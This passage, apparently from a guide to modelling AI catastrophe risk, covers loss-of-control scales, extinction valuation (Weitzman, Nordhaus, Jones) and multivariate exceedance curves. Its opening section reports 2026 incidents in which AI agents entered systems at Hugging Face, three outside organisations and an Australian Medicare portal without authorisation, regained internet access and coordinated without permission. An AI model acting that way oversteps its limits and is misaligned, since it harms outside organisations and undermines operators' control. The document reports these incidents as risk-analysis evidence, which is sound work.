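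According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and ran code on dozens of its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and removed it. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, and Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day and linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next. OpenAI (2026) had reported in an earlier disclosure that the agents had used four accounts on other companies' services.

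The news led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could contact hadn't noticed anything. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a real database. In another, a model's code ran on 15 outside systems.

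In the third incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). In its notice, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept its access. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

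| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | About 700 agents, dozens of servers at Hugging Face | Six test runs, three organisations | One agent, one portal |
| Start to detection | 2 to 5 days at Hugging Face, 8 at OpenAI | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 54 days |
| Detection to containment | Within the same week at Hugging Face; OpenAI began stopping runs the same day | Tests stopped the same day | No continuing access found |
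| Reported harm | Some internal data and credentials | Credentials, database rows, code on 15 systems | Non-public files, no patient records found |
| Control level | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The Hugging Face case gets a 2 because OpenAI's security team responded to trouble from the agents in early July, but the agents had regained internet access by 8 July. A rater could argue that the Medicare case is also a 2, since the portal had refused the agent's requests. The table doesn't count a website's refusal as an attempt to stop the agent, but the scale would need to state that rule.

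Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models' alignment. It had told the models that they had no internet access when they did, so they mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. The distinction matters for preventing a repeat, but the level should be the same either way, because nobody meant the models to enter those systems.

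All three incidents score zero control-hours because no critical function was outside human direction. The levels are more useful for incidents this small. The invented event set has no level 2 events, so a working model would need to add some.

### Late discovery and missing incidents

An agent can be out of control for much less time than it takes to detect the incident. Information Age reports that the Medicare intrusion took place between about four and five in the morning, and it was discovered 54 days later. If the intrusion lasted an hour, using the 54 days as its duration would overstate it by a factor of about 1,300.

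The starting date can be just as uncertain. OpenAI's alert came 8 days after the agents entered Hugging Face, but 68 days after the first unauthorised message between agents, on 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled the problems in July did not understand what it meant. A modeller should record when the activity began, when somebody first saw it, when somebody understood it, and when it stopped.

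Slow detection also hides recent incidents. Suppose discovery takes 60 days on average, and an undiscovered incident is equally likely to be found on any day. People would so far have found only about 48% of the incidents from the past 90 days, so a modeller who used the raw count would report about half the true frequency. Counts can also rise because people search more, even if agents are behaving no worse. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review, carried out after the Hugging Face attack, of what Information Age describes as "billions" of runs.

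### From small incidents to levels 4 and 5

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The attack is good evidence that agents can get around technical controls and work together without permission, but much weaker evidence about whether people could regain control of a power grid from AI systems that resisted. All three incidents involved models being tested or used internally, without the usual safeguards, and stopping them didn't require shutting down anything the public depends on.

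Suppose companies discover five incidents a year at level 1 or higher. If each level is a tenth as common as the one below, incidents reach level 4 once in 200 years. If each is a third as common, they reach it about once in five years. The incidents of 2026 fit either assumption. The published scenarios don't show which is right either, because the 12 that Stix and colleagues costed are all far more severe than anything that has happened.

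Near misses can also change the frequency they are used to estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their testing after July, which may make a repeat less likely, while more capable agents may make it more likely. A modeller can use the incidents to estimate levels 1 and 2. For levels 4 and 5, it would be better to estimate separately how often AI systems run a critical function, how often they stop following instructions, and how often operators then fail to take over. Override drills could provide some data on the last of these.

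### How much delegation is a loss

People disagree most about whether humans have lost control when they chose to put an AI system in charge. An agency that lets AI decide every benefit claim hasn't obviously lost control, because it knows what it has delegated and can take the work back. But if the agency then dismisses its trained staff and would need a year to process claims without AI, it can't readily regain control, even though it agreed to every step.

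The claimants may think control was lost from the start, because they never agreed to the arrangement and may have no human to appeal to. Whether control has been lost can therefore depend on whether it is measured for the officials who run a system or for the people it governs.

This disagreement affects event D more than any other. If the standard is the officials' control, D stays at level 1, and events reach level 3 or higher once in 909 years. If benefits count as a critical function and the claimants' lack of any say counts as lost control, D moves to level 3, and the return period for events at level 3 or higher falls to about 20 years. A modeller should choose the standard before running the model and also show the curve under the other standard.

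## Irreversible and civilisation-ending outcomes

The top level of the control scale contains only event F, human extinction, which dominates any average that includes it. Together, the six events cause an average of 830,541 deaths a year, and F accounts for 820,000 of them (98.7%). F's frequency is invented, and a modeller would struggle to defend it against a figure ten times higher or lower.

| Frequency of F | Average deaths a year | At least 10,000 deaths | At least 5 million deaths |
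|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 92,541 | Once in 19.2 years | Once in 498 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 830,541 | Once in 19.2 years | Once in 476 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,210,541 | Once in 18.9 years | Once in 333 years |

The average rises almost 90-fold from the first row to the last, but the curve hardly changes at 10,000 deaths. It changes more at 5 million deaths, where the only other event left is event C, the AI-assisted pathogen release.

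Simulation adds random error to this. A 10,000-year run has a 37% chance of containing no F, which would give about 10,500 deaths a year, and an 18% chance of containing two, which would give about 1.65 million. For F, it is better to multiply the frequency by the deaths directly.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that extremes can dominate an average whenever a loss has no clear upper limit. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) is about global warming, but it lists runaway computer systems among the comparable risks.

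Weitzman's "dismal theorem" starts from how much consumption people would give up today for one extra unit in the future. The extra unit is worth more if they turn out to be poor, so the amount depends on the average marginal utility of future consumption, where marginal utility is the welfare gained from one more unit. If C is future consumption as a multiple of today's and η is relative risk aversion, marginal utility is C^(−η) times today's level. With η = 2, it rises 100-fold if consumption falls to a tenth of today's, and 10,000-fold if consumption falls to a hundredth.

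Second, suppose the logarithm of future consumption has a normal distribution. If modellers know its spread, the probability of a fall in consumption declines so quickly with the size of the fall that the average stays finite. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it could be larger than the data suggest. Allowing for this turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, in which the probability of extreme falls declines much more slowly (a "fat tail").

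The table compares the two cases, using a known spread of 1 and a fat tail that declines with the fourth power of the fall in log consumption. Both probabilities are set to 1 where a tenth of consumption is left.

| Consumption left | Marginal utility | Probability × utility, known spread | Probability × utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3.5 | 625 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.0006 | 12,300 |
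| 0.01% | 100 million | Almost 0 | 391,000 |

The deepest falls add almost nothing to the total when the spread is known, but with the fat tail each row adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit.

More data can't remove the infinity, because any finite number of observations leaves a fat tail, but it does lower the level of consumption at which the contributions start growing again. With 20 observations, an estimated spread of 1 and η = 2, that level is about 0.07% of today's consumption, or roughly $11 a person a year. With 100 observations, it is a tiny fraction of a cent a year for the whole world, which is too little for any possible economy. The theorem is therefore most worrying where data are scarce, as they are for AI.

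Weitzman didn't conclude that anyone should pay an infinite amount. He set a minimum level of consumption, D, below which society in effect dies. He tied it to a parameter λ, which works like a VSL for civilisation, measured in multiples of current consumption:

D = (1 + (η − 1)λ)^(−1/(η − 1))

With η = 2, society would give up a share λq ÷ (1 + λq) of its consumption to remove a probability q of falling to that level. The result below uses F's yearly risk of 0.0001 and world consumption rounded to $130 trillion.

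| λ | Minimum consumption | Share society would pay | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% of today's | 1.0% | $1.3trn |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.1% | $11.8trn |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% | $65trn |

Weitzman took λ = 100 from studies of individual lives and thought the value for civilisation was presumably much higher. Nobody knows how much higher, so the finite number that replaces the infinity is mostly a guess.

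### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are limited and don't cover many kinds of uncertainty. He examined two of them in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

One condition is that marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus considered this unrealistic. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

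The other condition is that the tail is fat enough. In his simplified version, 1/C follows a Pareto distribution, a fat-tailed distribution in which a smaller exponent k makes extreme falls more likely. Average marginal utility is infinite only if risk aversion is at least 1 + k. Nordhaus estimated k from collapses in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate was 4.22 for falls of more than about 15%, and 2.36 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that the theorem would require risk aversion of about 4 or more, which he thought was higher than people normally show.

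This is only partly reassuring, because the estimated threshold for the deepest falls is about 3.4, within the range of 2 to 5 that economists often use. National collapses are also a poor guide to F, because the rest of the world could still trade and send aid.

Nordhaus's most useful point for a modeller is that the theorem doesn't include policy. F matters to a decision only if the decision changes F's frequency. For example, a safety rule that halves the frequency of C and doesn't affect F saves an average of 5,000 lives a year, however likely or terrible F is.

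Weitzman (2009) answered the 2009 version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He agreed that capping utility or cutting off the distribution easily removes the infinity, but argued that the large number left behind depends on obscure details of how the modeller does this. He still favoured doing the calculation with many different assumptions about extremes, and respecting any conclusion that held under all of them.

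### Putting a limit on utility

*Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* points out that infinite expected utility is inconsistent with the axioms of expected utility theory, so economists have to either exclude fat-tailed distributions or use a bounded utility function. It proposes several that are bounded both above and below. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2016) derives the conditions a utility function must meet to keep the results finite under heavy tails. The standard power function doesn't meet them, and Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues found that it made the results fragile when they added Weitzman's kind of uncertainty to Nordhaus's climate model.

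A limit guarantees a finite answer, but not necessarily a sensible one. For example, the utility function 1 − e^(−2C) has a risk aversion of 2 at today's consumption and a lowest value of zero. Under this function, society would pay only 0.03% of its consumption to remove F's yearly risk, or about $5 a person, compared with $1,000 a person in the VSL calculation. Both functions treat ordinary risks similarly, so we can't use evidence about how people handle ordinary risks to decide which is right for extinction.

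### Heavy tails with a limit on deaths

Deaths have a natural limit, because no event can kill more people than are alive. But a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to past disasters can ignore that limit and give an infinite average. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2020), in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, studied 72 epidemics and found a tail heavy enough to do this. Their solution is to stretch the scale. If Y is the number of deaths, L the smallest death toll counted and H the world's population, they calculate

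Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) ÷ (H − L))

For most epidemics, Z is almost the same as Y. As Y approaches the whole population, Z goes to infinity, so a distribution with no upper limit can be fitted to Z. Converting back to Y then gives a finite average.

Suppose an event set includes only disasters that kill at least a million people, and Z has a Pareto tail. The average death toll per disaster is about 80 million if the tail exponent is 0.6 and about 24 million if it is 0.8. The upper limit on deaths keeps both averages finite, but the choice of exponent still changes the average by a factor of more than three.

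The fitted tail also implies a probability of extinction. About 1 in 1,500 of these disasters would leave less than one survivor if the exponent is 0.6, and about 1 in 16,500 if it is 0.8. No epidemic on record supports either number, so a modeller shouldn't take F's frequency from a fitted tail.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect heavy-tailed losses from AI. In the model, a control parameter such as computing power or the intensity of attacks varies randomly. The loss is zero while the parameter stays below a critical threshold and jumps once the parameter crosses it. The chance of a very large loss then equals the chance that the parameter exceeds the threshold by a certain margin.

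Most of the model's apparent results are assumptions. If losses are proportional to how far the parameter passes the threshold, they have a heavy tail only if the parameter already has one. The paper is also inconsistent about losses near the threshold. Its proof assumes that losses are largest just above it, but in its worked example a slight overshoot causes only a minor accident and losses grow from there. Perrier uses no AI data and so gives no number for F.

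### Four ways to show event F

| Method | Result for F | What a reader could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar cap of $500trn | $50bn a year | Extinction is 100 times as bad as C |
| Value based on VSL or consumption | $1.3trn to $65trn a year | Somebody has measured what survival is worth |
| Point at the end of the deaths curve | 8.2 billion deaths, once in 10,000 years | F is a larger version of C |
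| Separate statement | 0.01% a year | The curve shows the worst that can happen |

The dollar cap is close to the total wealth of the world's households. Including F at this cap raises the average annual loss from $23.5 billion to $73.5 billion, but implies that removing the risk of F is worth only $6 per person per year. Doubling the cap would double F's contribution, and nothing about extinction justifies choosing one cap over another.

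A value based on VSL or consumption at least reflects what people might pay for safety. It suits a government comparing safety budgets, provided the government shows several values of λ. Modellers should exclude it from the average annual loss, because even the lowest value in the table would dominate that average.

The deaths curve is accurate with F on it, but easy to misread. A reader who drew a straight line between C and F on logarithmic axes would conclude that disasters that kill at least 100 million people happen once in about 1,600 years. In the event set, only F is that large, and it happens once in 10,000 years. A working model would need events between C and F.

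A separate statement avoids these problems, but if someone copies the curve into a presentation without it, C looks like the worst case. The safest choice is to use the separate statement and also mark F on the deaths curve, with a label but no connecting line.

Truncation is worse than any of these methods. A model that stops at the 5,000-year return period drops F, and with it 98.7% of the expected deaths. A model that caps deaths at 100 million per event keeps F but gives it an average of 10,000 deaths a year, the same as C, so nothing in the output would show that F kills everybody.

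### What is lost beyond present lives

Derek Parfit asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the larger difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second would also prevent everything people might have done over the billion years that Earth may remain habitable.

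A count of deaths can't show this, because the two wars would kill 8.12 billion and 8.2 billion people, a difference of 1%. But suppose that without a war the population would stay at 8.2 billion and people would live for 80 years. About 100 million people would be born each year, or about a trillion over 10,000 years. If each of those lost births counted as much as a death, F's average would rise from 820,000 a year to about 103 million. That figure depends mostly on how far ahead the modeller looks, and a longer horizon would raise it further.

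Many philosophers deny that a missing life is a loss of this kind, because someone who is never born isn't there to be harmed. On that view, F is terrible because of what it does to the people alive at the time. Critics reply that the same reasoning would make it hard to object to a policy that left future people with miserable lives, if different people would have been born without it. Samuel Scheffler took a middle position in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), arguing that much of what people value, such as research or raising children, depends on others living after them. Present people would therefore lose more than their lives in an extinction.

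A catastrophe model can't settle this disagreement. Modellers can report the deaths of living people and state separately that the figure gives no weight to future generations. Counting a trillion future lives in the main result would make a contested moral view look like an output of the model.

Some permanent losses don't involve extinction. Suppose there is a seventh event, G, with the same frequency as F, in which AI systems permanently take over most critical functions but nobody dies and the economy keeps growing. G adds nothing to average deaths or economic loss, and a report that gave only the extinction probability would leave it out. With G included, the yearly probability of an irreversible outcome would be 0.02%, twice the probability of extinction.

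Permanence is also hard to verify. After 50 years without control, people might still regain it in the next century. A modeller should state what would make recovery impossible, or report the chance that the loss lasts more than, say, 100 years. Disasters that kill most people also need an estimate of the chance that survivors never recover. If an event that killed 99% of people had a 10% chance of preventing any recovery, a tenth of its frequency would count towards the total for irreversible outcomes.

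### What growth models conclude

Economists have also asked how much extinction risk is worth accepting for the benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considered a society in which AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, and they should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches 10% ÷ 1% = 10.

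| Relative risk aversion | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2.4% |

The society in the first row accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, while the others stop within five years. More risk-averse people gain less from becoming very rich, so they have less reason to gamble. At F's yearly risk of 0.01%, even a society with a risk aversion of 2 would continue for about 50 years and accept a total risk of 0.5%. Jones also found that people would accept more risk if AI lengthened their lives, because they would then be trading one risk of death for another.

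His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified even without giving any weight to future generations.

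The result depends on how much of the risk the spending removes. F's risk over ten years is about 0.1%, so removing all of it would be worth about $1,000 a year to each American, a little over 1% of GDP per person. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth about $100 a year.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compared scenarios ranging from extinction to extreme abundance. They found that even a low probability of extinction justified large investments in safety, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop the technology at all. Like Jones, they had to assume the probabilities. A government can use such models to work out what follows from a 1% risk, but not to estimate the risk itself.

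### How to report the probability

The extinction probability should appear by itself, with its source and a range. The source will usually be judgement, because the past contains no human extinctions. Carpenter and colleagues warn against the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert on AI risk gave 3%. Spread evenly over the period, these are yearly risks of about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,600. In the event set, they would contribute averages of about 410,000 and 3.2 million deaths a year.

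The report should give averages both with and without F. In the example, it could give an average of 10,541 deaths a year from the other five events and 830,541 with F included, and note that the 0.01% yearly chance of extinction is an assumption. The $23.5 billion average economic loss should keep its note that F is left out. The report should state any limit on deaths or losses beside the result, along with the events it affects.

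## Exceedance curves for several kinds of loss

A modeller who reports extinction separately still has to present dollars, deaths and control levels, which have no common scale, but exceedance curves don't need one. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and a measure of damage. The damage can be a vector, which is a list of several numbers, such as lives lost and property lost.

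They also described risk as "probability and consequence", not probability times consequence, because multiplying can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent minor accident.

With two kinds of loss, the curve becomes a surface whose height above any pair of thresholds is the probability that the damage passes both. Kaplan and Garrick took an example from a hearing on moving spent nuclear fuel by train. For a 1,000-mile shipment, the chance that at least one person would receive at least the smallest dose listed was about 12 in a million. The chance that at least 1,000 people would each receive at least 1,000 times that dose was about 2.6 in a million.

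### Storing several losses for each event

The invented event set stores losses this way, with a column for each kind. A loss that nobody has estimated should stay blank. If the software stores event F's economic loss as zero, the dollar curve omits F, which is human extinction. The calculations below count F as exceeding every dollar threshold.

In a working model, each event has a range of possible losses, and the modeller has to simulate the different kinds of loss from an event together. Suppose one in ten occurrences of event B, the AI-enabled malware, costs at least $1,000 billion, and one in ten kills at least 10,000 people. If the simulation draws the two losses independently, B reaches both thresholds at a rate of 0.0002 a year, or once in 5,000 years. But the same long outage would probably cause both losses, and if they always coincide, the rate is 0.002 a year, or once in 500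 years. The dollar curve and the deaths curve are the same in both cases.

### What separate curves hide

The simplest report has one curve for each kind of loss. It needs no prices or weights, and each reader can go straight to the loss they care about. But it doesn't show whether the losses happen together.

Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of losing at least $500 billion and a 1% chance of at least 10,000 deaths. One kind of disaster might cause both losses, or each might come from a different, unrelated kind.

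| Yearly probability | Same disaster | Unrelated disasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least $500bn | 1% | 1% |
| At least 10,000 deaths | 1% | 1% |
| At least one of the two | 1% | 1.99% |
| Both in the same year | 1% | 0.01% |

A treasury would want to know which column applied to it. In the first, it would pay for emergency care in the same year that its tax revenue collapsed. In the second, it would face a disaster about twice as often, but almost never both the expense and the loss of revenue in the same year.

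### Joint exceedance

*On the return period and design in a multivariate framework* (Salvadori, De Michele and Durante, 2011) distinguishes an "or" case, where at least one loss exceeds its threshold, from an "and" case, where all of them do. The state AI laws use the "or" case for deaths and property damage.

In the running example, events B, C, D, E and F each meet at least one of three thresholds: a cost of at least $500 billion, at least 10,000 deaths, or control level 4. Their combined rate is 0.0731 a year, or about once in 14 years. Only C (the AI-assisted pathogen release) and F meet both the cost and death thresholds, and their combined rate is 0.0021 a year, or about once in 476 years.

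Event D, the slow harm from faulty decision systems, accounts for 68% of the "or" rate. The control threshold adds nothing to the rate, because F and event E, the reversible loss of control over infrastructure, already pass the dollar threshold. Doubling E's frequency would raise the rate by only 1.4%, so a regulator who monitored only this rate for signs of lost control would probably miss them.

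A table of "and" rates gives more detail. Its first row is the ordinary deaths curve, and its first column is the ordinary dollar curve.

| Economic loss | Any number of deaths | At least 1,000 | At least 10,000 | At least 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 0.1731 | 0.0731 | 0.0521 | 0.0021 |
| At least $20bn | 0.1231 | 0.0231 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| At least $500bn | 0.0231 | 0.0231 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
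| At least $1,000bn | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |

Readers can get the "or" rate for any two thresholds from the same table by adding the two separate rates and subtracting the "and" rate. For $500 billion and 10,000 deaths, that is 0.0231 + 0.0521 − 0.0021 = 0.0731. With a third kind of loss, the table needs a third dimension and few people will read it, so it is better to show a few pairs that matter to the decision.

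The modeller also has to say whether "together" means in the same event or in the same year. If B and D happen in the same year, that year includes both a $500 billion loss and 10,000 deaths. If such years count, the combination happens about once in 322 years instead of once in 476.

People who have only the separate curves may combine them into a disaster that is much too severe. For a dam in northern Italy, Salvadori and colleagues separately estimated the 1,000-year values of a flood's peak flow, its volume and the starting water level. A flood with all three values would raise the water to 784.8 metres above sea level, over the top of the dam at 784 metres. When they chose a flood with a joint return period of 1,000 years, the water reached only about 782 metres. An AI modeller who took the 200-year loss from every curve and called the result "the 200-year catastrophe" would make the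 same mistake.

### The Kendall return period

It is obvious which of two events is worse when there is only one kind of loss, but according to a preprint of the dam paper, events have no natural order when there are several. For example, event E costs twice as much as event B but kills half as many people.

This causes a problem for "and" return periods. Events at least as bad as B on both losses happen once in 45 years, and events at least as bad as E on both happen once in 323 years. E therefore looks much rarer than B. But someone who prepared for every event at least as bad as B on both losses wouldn't have prepared for E, because E kills fewer people than B.

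Salvadori and De Michele's solution is the Kendall return period. Each event first gets a score t, the share of all events that are no worse than it on any loss. If K(t) is the share of events that score t or less, and μ is the average time between events, then

Kendall return period = μ ÷ (1 − K(t))

This puts all events in a single order, so the group that B's return period describes includes every event with a longer return period. The formula assumes that losses vary smoothly. For the six invented events, the closest equivalent is one divided by the rate of events that score at least as high.

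| Event | Economic loss | Deaths | Score | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | $10bn | 10,000 | 0.289 | 5.8 years |
| A | $20bn | 0 | 0.578 | 8.1 years |
| E | $1,000bn | 1,000 | 0.583 | 43 years |
| B | $500bn | 2,000 | 0.693 | 45 years |
| C | $5,000bn | 5 million | 0.999 | 476 years |
| F | Counted as highest | 8.2 billion | 1 | 10,000 years |

The order is consistent, but it is a poor guide to severity. D kills 10,000 people but ranks below A, the defective model update, which kills nobody. This happens because A is common and the score depends on how often the milder events occur. If A's frequency fell from 0.10 to 0.04, D would rank above A, although the damage from each event would be the same.

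The score is also easy to misread as a probability. For the dam, a Kendall return period of 1,000 years corresponded to a score of about 0.947. Someone who read the score as a probability would use 0.999 and design for a flood that comes about once in 3 million years.

Gräler and colleagues (2013), in *Multivariate return periods*, found it unclear how the various joint return periods compare or which one suits a given use. Serinaldi (2015), in *Dismissing return periods!*, argued that people already misunderstand return periods for a single loss, and that extending them to several losses adds new misunderstandings. He preferred to state the probability of exceedance over a chosen period. Over ten years, the running example has a 52% chance of passing at least one of the three thresholds and a 2.1% chance of an event with both $500 billion of losses and 10,000 deaths.

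That advice suits an AI report because a ten-year probability is easier to understand and still works if the frequencies change from year to year, as they probably will. The Kendall return period is best left to specialists who need to rank events with several kinds of loss in a single order for a technical reason, such as choosing test cases.

### Taking the worst level

The US Geological Survey (USGS) combines deaths and dollars more simply. Its PAGER system estimates the damage from an earthquake, usually within 30 minutes, and issues a colour-coded alert. USGS's *PAGER* (2010) gives the thresholds:

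| Alert | Deaths | Economic loss | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | Under $1m | None |
| Yellow | 1 to 99 | $1m to $100m | Local or regional |
| Orange | 100 to 999 | $100m to $1bn | National |
| Red | 1,000 or more | $1bn or more | International |

The higher of the two levels sets the overall alert, much as the worst criterion sets the rating on the nuclear scale. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010 killed 486 people. Based on PAGER's estimates, its alert would have been orange for deaths and red for economic loss, so the overall alert would have been red.

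USGS uses both measures because earthquakes do different kinds of harm in different places. In 2010, magnitude 7 earthquakes struck Haiti and the area near Christchurch, New Zealand. In an interview, USGS seismologist David Wald contrasted the Haiti earthquake, which killed hundreds of thousands of people, with the New Zealand earthquake, which damaged buildings but killed nobody. An alert based only on deaths would have been green for New Zealand.

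All six invented events would be red on this scale, so an AI version needs higher thresholds. Here is one possibility:

| Level | Economic loss | Deaths | Control level | Events | This level or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | $10bn | 1,000 | 1 | A | Once in 5.8 years |
| Orange | $100bn | 10,000 | 2 | B, D | Once in 14 years |
| Red | $1,000bn | 1 million | 4 | C, E, F | Once in 323 years |

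The last column is an exceedance curve for all three losses at once. It repeats the "or" calculation at each level, so the thresholds in each row have to mark comparable losses. USGS based its thresholds on past earthquakes and the responses to them. An AI modeller has few disasters to learn from, but could ask officials which losses would call for the same response.

The main drawback is that a single level can hide improvements. If a safety measure let operators keep control throughout E, E would still be red because of its $1,000 billion loss. PAGER's one-page report avoids part of this problem by showing separate levels for deaths and economic loss, along with the probability that each neighbouring level is correct.

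A high accuracy rate for such a system can also mislead. *PAGER 2.0* (Jaiswal, Wald and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% accuracy, mainly in separating earthquakes with little or no impact from the rest. But of 10,513 alerts between September 2010 and December 2025, 10,063 were green and only 45 were red. A system that always issued a green alert would have matched the final alert 96% of the time. The paper also reports that PAGER's economic estimates are more uncertain than its estimates of deaths.

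### How three governments combine losses

National risk assessments have to compare floods, pandemics and attacks, so governments have developed their own ways of combining different kinds of harm.

| Country | What it rates | How it combines the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 12 indicators | Converts each to Swiss francs and adds them |
| Netherlands | 10 criteria in the original method | Weighted sum |
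| United Kingdom | Seven broad categories | One overall impact score |

The Swiss method is the most explicit. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) covers deaths, injuries, people needing assistance, ecosystems, assets, economic output, supply disruptions, public order, territorial integrity, cultural heritage, national reputation and confidence in government. It assigns a monetary value to each unit of harm, such as CHF 7.4 million for a death, CHF 500,000 for a life-threatening injury and CHF 500 for each day one person lacks an essential good or service.

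Four of the indicators have no natural unit. For these, experts choose one of up to eight severity classes, and each class is given the average value of asset losses in the same class. A lasting and severe loss of public confidence in government is in the top class, worth CHF 87 billion, the same as about 12,000 deaths. One class lower, it would be worth CHF 27 billion, so much of the result depends on the wording of the classes. This is still better than adding up class numbers, because readers can see the monetary values and disagree with them.

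An AI modeller couldn't copy the Swiss results directly into an event set. The Federal Office rates one scenario in detail for each hazard, which gives a single point instead of a curve. For malicious events such as cyberattacks, it rates plausibility instead of likelihood, so there is no frequency to multiply by the loss.

The Federal Office lists a 2009 Dutch government guide among the work it built on. The original Dutch method had ten criteria, covering territory, international standing, deaths, injuries, physical suffering, costs, environmental damage, daily life, democracy and public anxiety. Experts rated each from A to E. Analysts turned the letters into numbers, took a weighted sum, and tried other weights to see whether the ranking changed.

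In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes scoring each category of impact from 0 to 5 and combining the scores. The 2023 register listed the categories as human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. An older edition, the *National risk register of civil emergencies*, scored deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact, then took the mean. Under that rule, an event that scored 5 for deaths and 0 for everything else would average 1, while an event that scored 2 for everything would average 2.

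The score only summarises more detailed records. Evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains that departments fill in a spreadsheet with specific information on each indicator. An AI modeller should publish figures like these next to any combined score.

### What a weight has to mean

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory behind weighted sums in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). In multi-attribute value theory, each kind of loss i gets its own value function vᵢ, which runs from 0 for the best outcome considered to 1 for the worst. The total is

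V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

A weight w therefore measures the harm of going from the best outcome to the worst on one kind of loss, relative to the same change on the others. It doesn't measure how important that kind of loss is in general. Suppose dollars and deaths each get a weight of 0.5, with straight-line scales that run up to $1 trillion and 10,000 deaths. Then 10,000 deaths count as much as $1 trillion, which is $100 million a death. If the modeller extends the deaths scale to 5 million to fit event C but keeps the same weights, each death counts as only $200,000. Equal weights produce both figures, so a committee that agreed "lives and money matter equally" would have accepted both without knowing it.

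A weighted sum also requires that the trade-off between any two losses doesn't depend on the others. This might not hold if one of the losses is loss of control. People might accept one amount of money for a higher risk of death while they govern themselves, but want a different amount if AI systems decided how the money was spent.

Averaging the weighted total over uncertain events requires the further assumption that suffering two losses together is neither better nor worse than suffering them separately. Suppose one coin toss leads either to a disaster that costs $500 billion and kills 10,000 people or to no disaster. A second leads either to a disaster that only costs $500 billion or to one that only kills 10,000 people. A weighted sum gives both tosses the same average. Someone who thinks it is worse to suffer both losses at once would prefer the second toss, so a weighted sum misrepresents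 their view. The average is also the same for the two columns in the earlier table of 1% risks. A modeller who uses weights should therefore still report at least one "and" probability.

### Break-even prices

Putting a dollar value on loss of control is difficult, but a user may not need an exact value. They can instead calculate the value at which their decision would change.

With lives valued at $10 million each and control left out, B's average loss is $10.4 billion a year and E's is $1.01 billion. E ranks above B only if reaching control level 4 adds more than $9.39 billion a year to E's average loss. E's frequency is 0.001 a year, so the break-even price of reaching level 4 is $9.39 billion ÷ 0.001, or about $9.4 trillion. The same calculation works for the other events.

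| For E to rank above | Level 4 must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| A. Defective model update | $1.0trn |
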